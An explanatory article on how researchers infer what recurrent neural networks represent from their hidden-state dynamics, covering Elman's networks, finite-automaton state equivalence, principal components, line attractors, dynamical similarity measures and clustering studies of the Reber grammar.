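# Inferring what a trained neural network represents from how its internal states change

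## What does it mean for a network's knowledge to lie in its transitions?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the function does some task well. A recurrent neural network takes in a sequence one item at a time, such as a sentence word by word, and at each step computes a list of numbers that it carries over to the next. Those numbers are its only memory of earlier items. Nobody puts a grammar or a dictionary into the network, and anyone who inspects it after training will find only the weights and the changing numbers they produce. Yet a trained network can predict that a plural subject will take a plural verb, even with several words in between. An observer can learn what the network has learned by watching its transitions, that is, which internal state each input moves it to and what it then predicts.

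In *Language as a dynamical system* (1995), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman claimed that the representations in networks of this kind are regions in a space of possible states, rather than the abstract symbols of older theories. He also claimed that the networks' rules lie in their dynamics, meaning the way a network moves from one region to another.

### The update rule

Elman's architecture, the simple recurrent network, computes its internal state at step t like this:

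hₜ = φ(U xₜ + W hₜ₋₁ + b)

The vector xₜ is the input. In Elman's simulations each word was a row of zeros with a single one at a randomly assigned position, so the input contained no information about whether the word was a noun or a verb. The vector hₜ is the hidden state, which holds the activations of the hidden units between input and output. U and W are tables of weights. U sets how strongly each input unit affects each hidden unit, and W sets how strongly each hidden unit's activation at the previous step does. The vector b holds a constant bias for each hidden unit. The squashing function φ maps any sum to a number within fixed limits. Elman used the logistic function, φ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose values lie between 0 and 1. Another set of weights turns hₜ into the output, which in a prediction task is a score for every word that might come next.

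*Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) describes a version of this feedback in which fixed connections of weight 1 copy the hidden activations to a set of context units at every step. The context units then feed into the hidden units at the next step. Training compares the predicted word with the actual next word and adjusts the other weights to reduce the error. It sets no targets for the hidden units, which come to encode whatever helps with the predictions.

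With k hidden units, each hidden state is a point in a space of k dimensions, the network's state space, and a sentence traces a path through it, a trajectory. The past enters the formula only through hₜ₋₁. So if two different histories bring the network to exactly the same point, no later input can ever bring out a difference between them. (A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, carries no such single state forward; it computes the vectors for each position in a sequence from those at all the earlier positions as well.)

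Each word's input vector xₜ has a single one and zeros elsewhere, so the product U xₜ is one column of U, a fixed vector for that word. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, writes the rule this way, with one vector per input symbol. A word therefore acts as a function from state space to itself, which adds the word's vector and the bias to the weighted previous state and squashes the sum to give the new state. Elman had this in mind when he adopted Wiles and Bloesch's suggestion that the inputs to such a network are operators rather than operands.

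### Symbols, rules and a combination lock

In the traditional account of language processing, a listener has a lexicon, which stores an entry for each word, and a set of rules for combining the entries. The entry for "boy" is the same wherever the word appears. To understand a sentence, the listener retrieves the entries for its words and combines them into a structure that contains them all at once.

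A simple recurrent network has no stored entry for a word that it can look up. "John" produces slightly different hidden states in different sentences because the states before it differ. Elman reports that all these states fall within one region, which he takes to correspond to the word. He cautions that the state after a word is, strictly, the result of processing the word in its context, and that calling it a representation of the word is looser.

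A network's update rule produces a next state for any word, including an ungrammatical one. The low score that the network gave the word one step earlier is what marks it as ungrammatical. Elman wrote in the 1991 paper that some sequences of words move the network through permissible states, while others "are not permitted; these are ungrammatical", but this cannot be literally true. The rule of agreement lies in the network's predictions in each region of its state space and in which words lead from one region to another.

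Elman compares a network to a combination lock. Each number moves the lock into a new internal state, and a number's effect depends on the numbers before it. When the lock opens, the numbers are "present" only in the sense that they led to the open state. Elman points out that the comparison is limited because a lock has one correct combination, while a network could be said to have a great many "open" states, for all the grammatical sequences it can follow.

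The network's knowledge is stored in its weights, and Elman agrees that the weights can count as implementing the grammatical rules. But the same W is used at every step for every word, so we cannot expect to find the rule of agreement in one part of it. The weights determine all the transitions at once, and a rule becomes visible only in how those transitions relate to one another. Calling the rules "implicit" doesn't help much either, because, as Elman argued in 1991, the label mostly reflects our own failure to work out what the network is doing.

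The lock also shows why an observer has to consider what would happen as well as what does. A lock with two of its three numbers already entered may look just like an untouched one, but the two would respond differently to the third number. The same holds for a network's hidden state. A transition disposition is how a network in a given state would change state, and what it would output, for each possible next input. It includes responses to inputs that did not come, which a trajectory leaves out. With a program, unlike a brain, an experimenter can find the disposition by restoring the same state and trying every input in turn.

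### Finite automata and equivalent states

The theory of machines defined only by states and transitions is older than Elman's networks. In 1959, Rabin and Scott's *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* defined a finite automaton by a finite set of internal states, a table that gives the next state for each pair of state and input symbol, an initial state, and a set of designated final states. The machine accepts an input if it is in a final state when the input ends. Rabin and Scott ignored how many wires or tubes a machine contained and wrote that once the table is drawn up, "the whole action of the machine is essentially described". They traced the idea back to the "nerve-nets" of McCulloch and Pitts, from which neural networks also descend.

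Marzouk defines both automata and recurrent networks as machines with a set of symbols, a set of states, an initial state, a transition function and an output function. If the set of states is finite and the outputs are 0 and 1, the machine is a finite automaton. If the states are vectors of real numbers and the transition function is the update rule above, it is a recurrent network.

Take a machine that reads strings of 0s and 1s and answers "yes" when the number of 1s is odd.

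| State | Answer | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | no | Even | Odd |
| Odd | yes | Odd | Even |

The string 0 leaves the machine in Even, 11 takes it to Odd and back to Even, and 1 leaves it in Odd. We can also compare these strings by their answers alone, without the table. If we add the same continuation, containing k ones, to each string, then the string starting with 0 has k ones in total, the one starting with 11 has k + 2, and the one starting with 1 has k + 1. Since k and k + 2 are both odd or both even, 0 and 11 get the same answer whatever the continuation is, and 1 always gets the opposite answer.

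The Myhill-Nerode theorem treats two prefixes as equivalent if every continuation, including the empty one, gives the same result after both. Similarly, two states are equivalent if they give the same outputs for every possible future input sequence. By the theorem, a finite automaton can recognise a language, meaning a set of strings, exactly when the prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes.

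If an automaton with r states recognises the language, then prefixes that lead to the same state must be equivalent, since the machine behaves the same way from there on, so there are at most r classes. Conversely, if there are finitely many classes, they can serve as the states of an automaton in which each symbol leads from the class of a prefix to the class of that prefix with the symbol added. These transitions are unambiguous because equivalent prefixes stay equivalent when the same symbol is added to both. Rabin and Scott note that no automaton for the language can have fewer states, and Marzouk adds that the minimal automaton is unique. Any other automaton of the same size for the same language differs only in the names of its states. Some languages have no finite automaton. Rabin and Scott's example is the set of strings with equally many 0s on either side of a single 1, where each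 number of opening 0s forms its own class.

A recurrent network with two hidden units can track whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the squashing function is a hard threshold that gives only 0 or 1. Let p be the first unit's value minus the second's, and let x be the incoming digit. At each step, the first unit becomes 1 if p + x is above 0.5, and the second becomes 1 if p + x is above 1.5; otherwise they become 0. The network starts at (0, 0), where a 0 leaves it unchanged and a 1 takes it to (1, 0). From (1, 0), a 0 again leaves it unchanged and a 1 takes it to (1, 1). From (1, 1), a 0 leads to (0, 0) and a 1 leads to (1, 0), as they do from (0, 0). The output is p, which is 1 after an odd number of 1s and 0 after an even number.

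So the strings 0 and 11 bring this network to two different but equivalent hidden states. The network visits three points, while the minimal automaton has two states. Distance doesn't show which points are equivalent either, because (1, 1) is closer to (1, 0), which behaves differently, than to (0, 0), which behaves the same.

In a trained network with smooth activations, each state usually corresponds to a cloud of points. Wiles, Blair and Bodén extend the definition of equivalent states to such networks in *Representation Beyond Finite States*: a region of state space counts as one state if all the points in it give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. If trajectories that start in the region later diverge and give different outputs for the same inputs, the region is not a single state, however compact it looks. Elman suspected in 1995 that automata theory would offer less insight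 into these networks than dynamical systems theory. He may well be right where the states can't be sorted into a finite table. The definition of equivalent states still applies, though, because it depends only on future outputs, which can be compared in a continuous space too.

### Why the next output is not enough

Two hidden states can differ in what they represent even when the network makes the same prediction from both. Two of Elman's test sentences, in his small artificial English, are "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". After the first three words of each, the grammar allows the same next words, including a plural verb. After the fourth word, the allowed words differ, because the main verb has to be "chases" in the first sentence and "chase" in the second. Treating the two earlier states as the same because their predictions agree would discard the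 number of the main subject, which the network has to carry across the clause.

The delay before two different states produce different outputs can be arbitrarily long. Suppose a machine outputs "yes" when the number of 1s it has read is a multiple of 100, and "no" otherwise. It outputs "no" after the string 1 and after the string 11, and continues to do so in both cases for any continuation of up to 97 symbols. After 98 more 1s, it outputs "no" in the first case and "yes" in the second.

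For finite automata of known size, a finite test can settle whether two states are equivalent. Rabin and Scott proved that if two automata disagree on any string, they disagree on one shorter than the product of their numbers of states. To compare two states of one machine, we can therefore start a copy of the machine in each state and try every string shorter than that bound. A trained network doesn't come with a known number of states. Unless something else limits that number, agreement over ten or a thousand further steps is evidence, but not proof, that two hidden states are equivalent.

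### Three questions about a network's states

Someone who studies a network through its transitions may want to know which hidden states are equivalent and how many states remain once those are merged. The two-unit network has two states after merging, Even and Odd.

A network's hidden states can contain a distinction that the network doesn't use. The two-unit network reaches (1, 1) only when the latest digit was a 1, and it is at (0, 0) only when the latest digit was a 0 or nothing has come in yet. A probe, which is a simple model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's hidden states, could therefore recover the latest digit whenever the count is even. But if an experimenter swapped one point for the other, no later output would change.

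The structure that the states form may depend on the training task. The two-unit network has Even and Odd states because its task was to tell odd from even. A network that predicts words may likewise track whether the subject is singular or plural only because its predictions depend on it, and Elman in 1991 described the hidden units as a memory that is "very task-specific". Neither counting the states nor showing that the network uses them will settle whether they amount to syntax or only to distinctions that the training task rewarded.

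## Why can't the hidden units simply be read one by one?

Noting when each hidden unit is active reveals what a network keeps in its hidden state if a designer has given every unit a role, such as representing the subject of the sentence. Elman calls such networks localist and thought they suited language badly, because a sentence with three clauses has three subjects, and a designer can't know in advance how many units to set aside for subjects. In his 1991 simulation he gave the hidden units no such roles, so he had to find out what their values meant.

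### Elman's simulation

The simulation's artificial English has 23 words: eight common nouns, the names John and Mary, twelve verb forms and "who". Each sentence ends with a full stop. Verbs agree with their subjects and come in three types. "Chase" and "feed" need a direct object, "see" and "hear" can take one, and "walk" and "live" can't. Any common noun can have a relative clause, which may contain another noun with its own relative clause, so the grammar allows sentences like "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear".

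Relative clauses complicate both agreement and objects. In "dog who boys feed sees girl", no noun follows "feed" because its object is "dog". The verb "sees" also has to agree with "dog", even though "boys" is closer.

The network had 70 hidden units. A diagram in the preprint of Elman's paper shows a layer of ten units on either side of them, which compressed the 26-unit input and output. Training had four phases, each with five passes through a new set of 10,000 sentences. All the sentences in the first phase were simple. Sentences with relative clauses then made up 25%, 50% and finally 75% of the set, and the mean length rose from about 3.5 words to 6.02, counting the full stop. The network had failed to learn the task in pilot runs that used the full range of sentences from the start.

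In most places, even a perfect network can't predict the next word with certainty, so the best it can do is score each word in proportion to its probability. Elman therefore froze the weights, ran the network on new sentences, and compared its output at each step with how often each word followed in that context. The error was 0.177, against 12.45 before training and 1.92 for a network that activates all its output units equally. The mean cosine of the angle between the network's scores and the probabilities was 0.852, where 1 would mean perfect proportion. The standard deviation was 0.259, and since a cosine can't exceed 1, some predictions must have been much worse than the average.

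After "boys who Mary chases", the network predicted a plural main verb rather than a noun, although a noun always follows "chases" in simple sentences. Its hidden state must therefore encode that "boys" is plural and that "chases" already has its object. Anyone could print the 70 activation values that make up this state.

### Two obstacles to direct inspection

Elman gives two reasons why we would learn little from printing out the hidden units' activations. First, nobody can visualize a space of 70 dimensions. Second, the distinctions that interest us need not correspond to individual units. In a distributed representation, many units together encode each distinction, and each unit helps encode many distinctions.

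Suppose a network with two hidden units has to keep track of its place in a three-word sentence and of whether the subject is singular or plural. It might use these hidden states:

| Place in sentence | Singular subject (unit 1, unit 2) | Plural subject (unit 1, unit 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Word 2 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Word 3 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |

A value of 0.6 in unit 1 could mean a singular subject at word 2 or a plural subject at word 3, and unit 2 is just as ambiguous. But unit 1 minus unit 2 is 0.2 for every singular subject and −0.2 for every plural one. The subject's grammatical number is therefore represented along a diagonal of state space rather than in either unit alone.

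Single units in larger networks are often harder to read. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues studied networks trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and could not interpret the activity of single units at a glance. They also cite evidence that units with a clear meaning matter no more to a network's performance than other units. An analyst who explains only the readable units may well miss the ones that performance depends on.

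### Principal component analysis

If the directions that matter aren't the units' own axes, we can rotate the axes and look again. Elman did this with principal component analysis, which chooses new axes by how much the hidden states vary along them. He passed the training set through the trained network and saved the hidden state after every word. With N saved states hₙ and their mean h̄, the covariance matrix is

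C = (1/N) Σₙ (hₙ − h̄)(hₙ − h̄)ᵀ

Its entry in row i and column j is large when units i and j tend to rise and fall together. The next step is to find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions that C stretches or shrinks without turning:

C vᵢ = λᵢ vᵢ

The eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the hidden states along vᵢ. Component 1 is the direction with the largest eigenvalue, component 2 is the direction with the next largest, and so on. These directions are all at right angles to one another. The coordinate of a hidden state h on component i is vᵢ · (h − h̄).

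For the six states in the table, each unit has a variance of 0.037, and the two units have a covariance of 0.017. Component 1 is then the sum of the two units, scaled to unit length. It accounts for 73% of the variance and indicates the position in the sentence. Component 2 is their difference, which accounts for the other 27% and indicates the subject's grammatical number.

A network with 70 hidden units has 70 components, and we lose nothing by switching to them as long as we keep them all. By looking at one or two components at a time, we may see a distinction that was spread over dozens of units.

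### What the trajectories showed

Elman ran the trained network on small groups of sentences that differed in one grammatical respect, and plotted their trajectories along a few components. Component 2 showed whether the main subject was singular or plural. On this axis, "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys" separate after the first word and come together again after the main verb. When a relative clause comes in between, as in "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the gap lasts until the main verb and then closes. The network had not seen either of these longer sentences in training. The gap closes at the right moment, since nothing after the main verb depends on the number of the main subject.

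The three types of verb differ along components 1 and 3. In "boy walks", "boy sees boy" and "boy chases boy", the state after the verb shifts systematically with the verb's need for an object. Subject nouns lie in the upper right of this plane and object nouns lie below them, so the state after "boy" depends on whether it is the subject or the object. Component 4 separates nouns from verbs, whatever their role.

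For relative clauses, Elman plotted components 1 and 11. The trajectory of "boy chases boy" starts at the lower left with the subject, moves up and to the left for the verb, and ends near the upper middle with the object. A relative clause traces much the same shape, but further left, slightly lower, and closer to the noun it modifies. A relative clause within a relative clause shifts the shape again. The size of the shift encodes how deeply the clause is embedded, but it is harder to say whether this makes it a syntactic representation.

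The encoding degraded after about three levels of embedding. This hurt sentences with a clause in the middle more, because the network still has to produce the right verb for the outer subject after the clause ends. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", no later word depends on the depth, so the network could have reused one pattern for both relative clauses, but it used different ones. Elman notes that Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland had found similar unnecessary distinctions in networks trained on sequences from a finite automaton.

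### The case of component 11

The components are ordered by variance, so the ten before component 11 each have at least as much variance as it does. Component 11 can therefore account for at most one eleventh of the total, or about 9%. An analyst who kept only the first few components, as many do, would still have seen relative clauses shift to the left, because that part of the shift lies along component 1. But they would have missed the slight downward shift and the rise from subject to verb, which both lie along component 11.

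Variance measures how widely the hidden states spread in some direction, and a network may make heavy use of a narrow spread. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the hidden activations, w · h. The components are uncorrelated, so the variance of this sum is

Σᵢ (w · vᵢ)² λᵢ

A component with a hundredth of another's variance therefore affects the sum just as much if the weights along it are ten times as large.

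In *Beyond Geometry* (2023), Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues reduced the hidden states of 240 networks to ten components before analysing them, reasoning that the rest had negligible variance. This was probably harmless for their task, because the networks had to remember three binary values and three components captured 95.9% of the variance on average. In Elman's network, however, the same cut would have discarded component 11.

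The opposite risk is that someone who knows what to look for may find a plane that shows it by luck, because seventy components make 2,415 possible pairs. Elman reports that the pattern held for all sentences of the same grammatical form, which makes luck unlikely. But he didn't change a hidden state along component 1 or component 11 to see whether the predictions would change too. The predictions got worse for deeply centre-embedded sentences, where the encoding also degraded, which suggests but doesn't prove that they depend on the encoding.

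### What cluster diagrams and projections leave out

Researchers also used hierarchical clustering to study hidden states. It joins the two most similar states, then the next most similar pair or group, until all the states are in one tree. The tree shows which states are close together, but not the direction in which they differ or which states follow them. For the two-unit network that tracks odd and even, a tree would join (1, 0) to one of the two equivalent states before joining those two to each other.

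Principal component analysis finds only straight-line directions. If a distinction depends on whether the coordinates on two components have the same sign, no single direction separates the cases, but later layers of the network can still separate them because they are nonlinear. Elman warned that his plots might be incomplete for this reason.

Another limit of trees and trajectory plots is that they cover only the states the test sentences reached, and don't show how the network would move from those states to others. To learn that, or how a small disturbance would affect the network, we have to analyse the update rule itself.

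### Fixed points and linearisation

A fixed point is a hidden state that the update rule maps to itself. Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for fixed points with the input set to zero, by a method that they credit to Sussillo and Barak (2013). If F stands for one application of the update rule and k for the number of hidden units, the method looks for states that minimise

q = (1/k) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

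They started the search from many states like those the network visits on real text, and accepted any result with q below 10⁻⁸. They found about 500 such points for each type of network.

Close to a fixed point h*, a nonlinear network behaves almost like a linear one. Writing Δh for the distance from h*, they use

Δhₜ = J_rec Δhₜ₋₁ + J_inp xₜ

The matrix J_rec contains the effect of a small change in each hidden unit on the next value of every hidden unit, and J_inp contains the effect of a small change in each input on those same values. For Elman's update rule, J_rec is the weight table W with each row multiplied by the slope of the squashing function at the corresponding unit.

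A disturbance along an eigenvector of J_rec with eigenvalue λ shrinks or grows by the factor λ at every step. Its time constant, τ = |1/ln|λ||, measures how many tokens (roughly words) the network's memory lasts in that direction. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives a memory of about 1.4 tokens, and 0.999 gives about 1,000.

"Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics" analyses four types of recurrent network trained on three collections of reviews. Its main example is an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what its state retains, trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variance of its hidden states, and the fixed points lay along a curve. Disturbances in most directions faded within a few tokens, but they lasted for about 1,000 tokens in the slowest direction, which ran along the curve,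 and about 100 in the next two. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so an early word's effect on the hidden state has mostly faded by the end, except for its push along the curve. Favourable words push the state one way, unfavourable words push it the other way, and neutral words hardly move it.

This arrangement is a line attractor, which means that the state settles onto the line and stays where the last input left it. In effect, the network counts favourable and unfavourable words. A plot of the trajectories would show the state drifting in one direction or the other, but not that it would stay in place if the input stopped.

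The linear approximation is good for a single step, with an error of around 10%. The errors accumulate over many steps, and a network that runs on the approximation alone classifies reviews much worse than the original. One of the plain recurrent networks learned a different solution, with an unstable oscillation.

Counting words can't account for phrases like "not bad". Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that another mechanism handles them, because gated networks did a few percentage points better than a model that ignores word order. Their results support this mainly for Yelp, where the LSTM scored 95.05% and the simpler model 93.37%. On IMDB film reviews, the simpler model scored 88.53%, better than any of the networks.

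A follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), did report the mechanism, in a network trained on toy reviews where "not" affected the next four words and "extremely" only the next one. The network again had a line attractor, and its linearised dynamics had separate, short-lived directions for the two modifiers.

The approach is still in use. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) studies the task of identifying what a user's request is for. It reports that when networks sort texts into N classes, their attractors generally form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a line for two classes and a triangle for three. In all these tasks, evidence for a few labels adds up over the text. Predicting the next word is a different kind of task, and networks trained to do it may not have such a simple structure.

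### Comparing the dynamics of two networks

Two networks can do the same task with their hidden states laid out differently, so a comparison has to ignore the layout. A common measure is the Procrustes distance, which is the mismatch that remains after rotating or reflecting one network's average trajectories to fit the other's as closely as possible. But different dynamics can produce trajectories of the same shape.

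A hidden state could be a single number that starts at 0 and follows the rule hₜ₊₁ = λhₜ + uₜ, where uₜ is the input. If λ is 1 and the inputs are 1, 1 and 1, the state goes through 1, 2 and 3. It goes through the same values if λ is 0.5 and the inputs are 1, 1.5 and 2. However, the effect of adding 0.1 to the state would be permanent with λ = 1 but would halve at every step with λ = 0.5.

Ostrow and colleagues tested a larger version of this problem, which they took from Galgali and colleagues. It uses three kinds of noisy network: one with two stable states, one with a line attractor, and one with a single stable state. The inputs are chosen to make the networks' average trajectories match. As *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) points out, any distance between average trajectories will therefore miss the differences between the networks.

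Dynamical similarity analysis, the method that Ostrow and colleagues introduced, told the three kinds apart almost perfectly. It joins each hidden state to a number of earlier ones to make one long vector, because nonlinear dynamics can become nearly linear when the vectors are long enough. It then fits a matrix A that predicts each long vector from the one before. To compare two networks, it looks for the rotation or reflection R that brings their matrices closest together:

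d(A₁, A₂) = min ‖A₁ − R A₂ R⁻¹‖, taken over all R

The noise in the networks helps, since it keeps nudging the states off their average path, and A then reflects how they respond.

The 240 networks trained on the memory task were the opposite case. Each network received occasional pulses of 1 or −1 on three channels and had to keep reporting the latest one on each. The networks had four architectures, but all solved the task with eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of values, arranged like the corners of a cube. The Procrustes distance grouped the networks by architecture, but dynamical similarity analysis put nearly all the pairwise distances close to zero. In another test of the method, Ostrow and colleagues gradually bent a line attractor towards a ring. The measured distance from the original line stayed near zero until shortly before the ends joined, then jumped to almost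 π/2.

### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

The method is supposed to detect topological conjugacy. Two update rules f and g are conjugate if there is a continuous one-to-one relabelling T of their states, with a continuous inverse, such that T(f(x)) = g(T(x)) for every state x. Taking a step and relabelling the state give the same result in either order. Two finite automata are related in the corresponding way if they differ only in the names of their states.

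*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) shows that dynamical similarity analysis can separate equivalent systems and match systems that aren't equivalent. A relabelling of states may stretch some parts of state space more than others, and then no rotation can match the two systems' matrices. In one test, on pairs of systems that differed only by such a relabelling, the distance rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8. A rotation can also match two matrices without corresponding to any relabelling. The paper's example is a pair of systems that shift endless sequences, one using two symbols and the other three. The infinite matrices that describe them match exactly, but one system has 2 × 2ⁿ states that recur after n steps and the other has 2 × 3ⁿ, so no relabelling can turn one into the other.

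A distance alone, small or large, therefore doesn't show whether two networks share their dynamics. The result for the memory task still holds, because the networks have the same eight fixed points regardless of the distance between them. Ostrow and colleagues had suggested allowing any invertible matrix instead of only rotations, which would account for the stretching but make false matches easier. Godara and colleagues allow only matrices that come from an actual relabelling. In their tests the correct relabelling was always among the candidates, so the method hasn't yet been shown to work on two networks whose relation is unknown.

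*Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) addresses the relabelling by learning a nonlinear change of coordinates that matches the trajectories of two models as nearly one to one as possible. The method also located limit cycles, which are trajectories that repeat forever, in recurrent networks trained on human brain scans.

*InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) accounts for inputs, which the original method ignores. Without this, two similar networks can be rated as different merely because they received different inputs. This matters a great deal for networks that process sentences, since they receive a new word at every step. InputDSA fits the rule xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ and compares A, the network's own dynamics, separately from B, the effect of the inputs. The paper applies it to 15 recurrent networks that had learned by trial and error to track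 a smell to its source. The five best networks were similar to one another in how inputs affected them and different from the five worst, but the two groups' own dynamics did not differ significantly.

The rule assumes that the effects of the input and the current state add together. In a simple recurrent network, the squashing function makes a word's effect depend on the current state, so the rule is approximate.

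A perfect test for conjugacy would still be too strict for some purposes. The network that tracks odd and even has three points and its minimal automaton has two states, so no one-to-one relabelling can match them, even though both produce the same output for every string. We have to merge the network's equivalent states before we can see that the two agree.

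## When do groups of similar hidden states match the states of the grammar?

We could tell which hidden states of the odd-even network to merge because we knew how each one behaved. A trained network reaches far too many states for that. A quicker method is to group states that lie close together and treat each group as one state, although in the odd-even network the nearest states were not equivalent. In *Graded State Machines* (1991), Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland grouped the hidden states of simple recurrent networks that had learned a known grammar, so they could check the groups against the grammar's states.

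### The Reber grammar

The psychologist Arthur Reber had used this small grammar to study how people learn artificial languages. The grammar starts every string with B at node 0. At each node, it follows one of two arcs at random and adds that arc's letter, until it reaches node 5 and ends the string with E.

| Node | Next letter, and the node it leads to |
|---|---|
| 0 | T → 1, or P → 2 |
| 1 | S → 1, or X → 3 |
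| 2 | T → 2, or V → 4 |
| 3 | X → 2, or S → 5 |
| 4 | P → 3, or V → 5 |
| 5 | E (end) |

Each of the five letters that can appear between the opening B and the final E is on two arcs, so you can't identify the node from the latest letter alone. In BTXX, for example, the letter after the first X must be X or S, while the letter after the second must be T or V.

Nodes 1 and 3 allow the same set of next letters, but they are not equivalent, because an S from node 1 leads back to node 1, while an S from node 3 leads to the end of the string. No other two nodes allow the same set of next letters. A network must therefore distinguish all six nodes to follow the grammar without mistakes.

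### Training and tests

The first network had three hidden units and learned to predict the next letter in 60,000 random strings of 3 to 30 letters. (The captions of the paper's cluster diagrams give 200,000 strings. So does the authors' earlier report, *Encoding Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1989), which adds that one three-unit network passed the tests after 60,000.)

If a letter comes next with probability p and its output unit has activation a, the expected squared error is

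p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a²

The derivative is 2a − 2p, so the error is smallest when a = p. Each of the two legal letters has a probability of 0.5 at every node except the last, so its ideal activation there is also 0.5. In practice the activation sometimes fell to about 0.3, so Servan-Schreiber and colleagues counted a letter as predicted if its activation was above 0.3.

The network accepted all of 20,000 new grammatical strings. It was also tested on 130,000 strings of random letters, and it accepted the 260 that happened to be grammatical and rejected the rest. Most of the random strings were easy to reject, because only two of the six possible symbols are legal after B. Two thirds of random strings therefore go wrong at the first letter after B, and only one in nine gets past the second. The network also predicted both legal letters and no others at every step of several extremely long strings,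 which is better evidence that it keeps track of its position in the grammar.

### Three hidden units

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues recorded the hidden state after every letter in a small set of grammatical strings, measured the straight-line distance between each pair of states, and built a tree by hierarchical clustering. The main branches of the tree matched the nodes of the grammar. Different letters that led to the same node produced states in the same branch.

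The paper prints the activations for the beginning of one string:

| String so far | Node | Hidden state | Main predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | (0.01, 0.00, 0.10) | T 0.53, P 0.38 |
| BT | 1 | (0.84, 0.00, 0.28) | X 0.56, S 0.39 |
| BTX | 3 | (0.74, 0.00, 0.93) | S 0.44, X 0.37 |
| BTXX | 2 | (0.06, 0.09, 0.99) | V 0.55, T 0.50 |

The first hidden unit is high at both node 1 and node 3, where the network has to make the same prediction, but the third unit has different values at the two nodes. The distance between the states at nodes 1 and 3 is 0.66, almost as large as the 0.69 between the states at nodes 2 and 3, which have no next letter in common.

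Each branch also had smaller branches for the different paths to its node. At node 5, strings ending in VV, PS and SXS formed separate groups, although only E can follow any of them. BT, BTS and BTSS all end at node 1. An automaton would be in the same state after each, but the network was in three slightly different states.

Some networks with three hidden units developed almost identical states for nodes 1 and 3, depending on their initial weights and training strings. Such a network can still predict correctly at both nodes, but it makes a mistake one letter later. For example, if the hidden state is the same after BT and BTX, it will also be the same after an X is added to each, giving BTX and BTXX. The network then makes the same prediction after both strings, although the grammar requires different ones.

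The two Xs are equally common in strings from this grammar, so a network that produces the same output after either one does best to give X, S, T and V an activation of 0.25 each. All four activations are below the threshold of 0.3, so the network would reject grammatical strings. A lower threshold would make it accept ungrammatical strings, such as those beginning with BTXT. An analyst who grouped hidden states by their next-letter predictions alone would make the same mistake as this network.

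### Fifteen hidden units

A network with fifteen hidden units passed the tests after only 20,000 strings, but its tree looked different because only nodes 4 and 5 had a single branch each. The states for nodes 1, 2 and 3 were split into separate branches by the arc that led to the node, so node 2, for example, had separate branches for P, T and X. Node 4 could hardly have been split this way, since the only arc into it is a V from node 2. Node 5 was therefore the only node where the network grouped states reached by different letters.

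The extra groups are redundant: they are equivalent states that the task doesn't require the network to distinguish. Merging them recovers the grammar. Someone who only counted branches might conclude that the smaller network had learned the grammar and the larger one had learned something else, even though both passed the same tests. A later handbook chapter, *The Simple Recurrent Network*, summarises the 1991 results as essentially one hidden pattern for each node. This is fair for the three-unit network, but Servan-Schreiber and colleagues called that network the exception rather than the rule.

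A network that makes no mistakes can have more states than the grammar but never fewer. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) cites a related 1996 proof by Casey. He showed that a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognise) must organise its state space to correspond to the automaton. Many groups of hidden states can still correspond to one state of the automaton, as in the fifteen-unit network.

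### Two pressures on the hidden states

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues attributed the groups to two influences. Training tends to produce similar hidden states wherever the network has to make similar predictions, and each letter leaves a trace in the hidden state whether or not the prediction depends on it. They argued that three hidden units leave so little room that the influence of the predictions dominates, while fifteen units leave room for the traces.

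Their conference paper, *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, gives good evidence that the traces don't come from training. A network in that paper learned 12 strings from a smaller grammar. Before training, its hidden states already formed clusters by letter, with subdivisions by path. After 100 passes through the strings, the information about the path had almost disappeared, and the network treated the two S arcs alike. By 700 passes it clearly distinguished them. It learned to use longer stretches of the path last.

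If the strings have a maximum length, the path to a grammar state can affect which letters may come next. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained another fifteen-unit network on 21 strings of at most eight letters. TSSXXV can continue with P or V, but TSSSXXV already has seven letters, so only a final V fits. The network gave P and V activations of 0.54 and 0.48 in the first case, and 0.02 and 0.97 in the second. It also separated its states by path after the V that ends a string, even though the next symbol there is always E. The tree therefore contained both useful and redundant distinctions, which could not be told apart by its shape.

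### Graded state machines

In the last experiment by Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, strings began with T or P, passed through a slightly simplified Reber grammar, and ended with the letter they had begun with. A finite automaton needs two copies of the middle part, one for each first letter. In the network, the hidden state mainly reflected the position in the middle part, and the first letter shifted it slightly, which they called "shading". They called such networks graded state machines because two of their states can be alike in one respect and differ slightly in another, whereas two states of an automaton are either the same or different.

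In the cluster tree, each place in the middle part had two neighbouring states, one for strings that began with T and one for strings that began with P. These states aren't equivalent, because the strings have to end differently. If we cut the tree so that each place forms one group, we lose the information about the first letter. The distance between states therefore doesn't reliably show whether they are equivalent, and the network for the original grammar even kept equivalent states far apart.

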